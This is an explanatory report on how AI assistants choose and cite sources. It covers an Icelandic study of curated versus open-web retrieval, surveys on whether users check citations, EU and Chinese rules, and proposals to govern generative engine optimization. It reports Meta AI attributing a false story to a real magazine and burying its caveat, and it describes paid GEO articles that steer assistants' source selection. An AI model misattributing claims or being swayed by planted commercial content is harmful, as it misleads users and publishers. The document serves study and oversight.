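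A citation is worth little to a small website that depends on advertising if the user never opens the page. *Great Disappearance Acts* (Friedmann, 2026) collects estimates of the lost traffic, which range from a 15% fall in clicks worldwide to losses of 30% to 90% in Google traffic at ten technology publications. Several of these estimates come from consultancies, and changes to Google's rankings or falling interest in a subject could explain part of the decline. Friedmann fears that independent sites will lose the income they need to survive. If that happens, assistants will eventually have fewer original pages to choose from, but the traffic figures don't yet show that.

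### An Icelandic test of two sets of sources

A public institution could avoid many bad sources by letting its assistant use only material its editors have approved. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested the drawbacks of this approach. They studied Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union, before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming membership talks.

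The researchers generated 287 questions from the public debate and had a system based on Google's Gemini answer each one twice. One version could use only about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013. The other searched the open web, with instructions to prefer authoritative sources and avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. Five reviewers assessed 262 answers based on the curated articles and 187 based on the web.

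| Result | Curated collection | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Had at least one source that a reviewer flagged | 6% | 35% |
| Publishable with minor edits, all answers | 52.4% | 67.3% |
| Publishable with minor edits, only where it answered the question | 87% | 72% |

The curated version usually indicated when it lacked the material, so it left many questions unanswered. Reviewers were more likely to consider the answers it did give publishable. But the last row doesn't compare the two versions on equal terms, because they answered different sets of questions.

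Flags on curated articles and web pages aren't directly comparable either, because reviewers could flag a curated article only for being out of date, and a web page only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant. Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness. In their comments, reviewers most often complained that the source was partisan, that it was an opinion piece, or that the answer cited a second-hand report when the original was available. But the 110 flags covered only about a tenth of all web citations, so a typical answer with a bad source also had several that nobody objected to.

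The reviewers, whom Einarsson and colleagues call domain experts, were five social science students chosen for their background in European affairs. They could see which version had produced each answer, and this may have influenced their judgement.

The system also never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source, in 287 web answers. Of the citations that the researchers could match to a national media survey, 57% were to outlets with right-leaning audiences. An outlet's audience doesn't determine whether an article is accurate, but a voter who relied on the service would have seen an unusual selection of the Icelandic press.

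Telling the model which sources to prefer helped only a little. In a separate experiment, a list of trusted sites in the prompt raised those sites' share of citations from 12% to 21%. An institution that wants to exclude a source will probably need software that blocks it.

A service could try the curated collection first and search the web only when the collection has no answer. This would keep the better-vetted answers, but it would send the most current and contested questions to the web. The collection dated from 2013, and it failed most often on questions about competing positions in the debate. Updating it would fill some of these gaps but would require paying experts to write new articles. Einarsson and colleagues are also wary of strict limits on sources, because they see a risk in letting a public body decide what citizens may read about a referendum.

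### Do users check the sources?

According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of people in 27 countries say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. These figures are rough because surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

The 4% who say they click through often is a share of all respondents, including people who never use chatbots for news. Only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, and about four in ten of them say they click through often. These users are also unusually interested in news. Reeves (2026) notes in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users in general say they click through to links.

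People who click from a chatbot are more likely than those who click from search or social media to want to verify the news or learn about its source. Doubt therefore leads some users to check, but in Simon's survey, 75% of people who used AI for factual questions trusted the answers. Only 21% said they used AI because it was more reliable than other sources, while 64% chose it for speed and ease.

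A badly sourced answer may not look suspicious. In the Icelandic test, web answers with flagged sources did not differ significantly from the rest in how well they read or whether they addressed the question. They scored slightly lower on both, so a larger test might find a difference, but it would be hard for an ordinary reader to notice.

Warnings in an AI assistant's answer can come too late. When NPR asked Meta AI about a false story that Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to a real French magazine, which had never published it. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph that there was no official confirmation. A user who read only the opening would have believed the story and thought it came from a reputable magazine.

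Errors in AI summaries can also hurt the publisher. The EBU report cites BBC research in which 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

In the Reuters Institute's survey, 33% of people who use chatbots for news had asked one to assess how reliable a source was. This can help because models can rate well-known sites fairly accurately but don't always use those ratings when they answer. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he usually gets a better answer by asking the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again. Asking would help less with an obscure site, because the model may have no information about it.

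### Who can check the selection?

Outside researchers see only part of the selection, and they can't force a company to explain or correct what they find. The EBU wants AI companies to regularly publish their own error rates by language and market. That would help smaller languages most, because a good average can hide poor results in a language such as Icelandic. But a company that chose its own test questions could still make its error rates look lower than they are.

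Since 2 August 2026, a transparency rule in the EU's AI Act has applied to AI-generated text published to inform the public, according to the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026). The rule covers whether publishers disclose that AI wrote a text, but not which sources an assistant chooses.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer, because it places extra duties on very large search engines. In October 2025, Maristany de las Casas reported that ChatGPT was approaching the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. He also asked the European Commission to clarify how its sanctions on Russian state media apply when a chatbot cites them. He wants companies to block such sources or label them clearly. A label seems better when a user asks what Russian media are claiming, since a block would remove the evidence the user asked for.

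China regulates recommendation algorithms directly. Friedmann examines those rules and the EU's AI Act, mainly as they apply to platforms that quietly make users' posts less visible, and concludes that neither ensures fairness, transparency or a way to seek redress. The Chinese internet regulator's bulletin against GEO marketing is aimed at the people who supply the pages.

One in five people in Britain now use AI to get news, according to a 2026 survey by the communications regulator Ofcom (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). Such surveys show how many people the assistants' selection of pages could affect, but checking the selection itself requires testing the assistants.

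### Proposals for governing GEO

The most detailed proposals concern commercial influence. In the June 2026 position paper *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues argue that users and publishers need a way to understand and challenge an assistant's choice of sources. They propose a short panel that explains why the assistant gave an answer and a button that shows alternative evidence. They also want regulators to require companies to describe how they decide which sources are eligible, which to filter out and which to cite.

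One objection is that citations already let users challenge an answer, much as links do in ordinary search. Wen and colleagues reply that citations show only the sources that were selected, so a kettle maker whose page never reached the model can't learn why from them. This is a strong reply on behalf of publishers, but for users the panel would have the same weakness as citations, because it would help only those who open it. A detailed account of the selection rules would also help anyone trying to manipulate them, so regulators would have to accept a general description or give the details only to auditors.

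The second proposal is to tell users when a commercial connection has influenced an answer. Critics object that such labels would often be wrong and can make people distrust accurate information. Wen and colleagues would therefore label only clear cases, such as pages with affiliate links or code that marks a link as sponsored, and would test the wording on users first.

This would reduce false accusations, but it would miss the influence that is hardest for readers to detect. The paid articles that Tang and colleagues traced usually disclosed nothing, so a blogger who marked an affiliate link would get a label but a company that bought hundreds of unmarked articles would not. Wen and colleagues also want platforms to demote or exclude sources that hide commercial influence. Without that penalty, labels could give sources a reason to hide it.

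Others argue that better filters will make such rules less necessary, because assistants will learn to reject poor evidence. Wen and colleagues answer that filters don't reveal commercial ties, which readers may want to know about even when the content is accurate.

Wen and colleagues' last proposal is to test live assistants regularly. Auditors would send a fixed set of questions every day for two weeks and then weekly, recording which sites each assistant cites and how long each site keeps being cited. They estimate that an audit through public APIs would cost only $50 to $300. They accept that companies' systems are hard to observe and that experiments on fixed collections are easier to repeat, so they would use live audits alongside such experiments.

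In a small test, researchers reworded 30 questions without changing the meaning and put both versions to seven OpenAI and Gemini models. With the Gemini models, the cited sites changed for every question. Some of this may be the ordinary variation that Grossman and colleagues found between identical queries. An auditor would have to repeat each question several times before attributing a change to the wording, an update or a marketing campaign. Cheap API audits would also miss some of what people see in the consumer apps.
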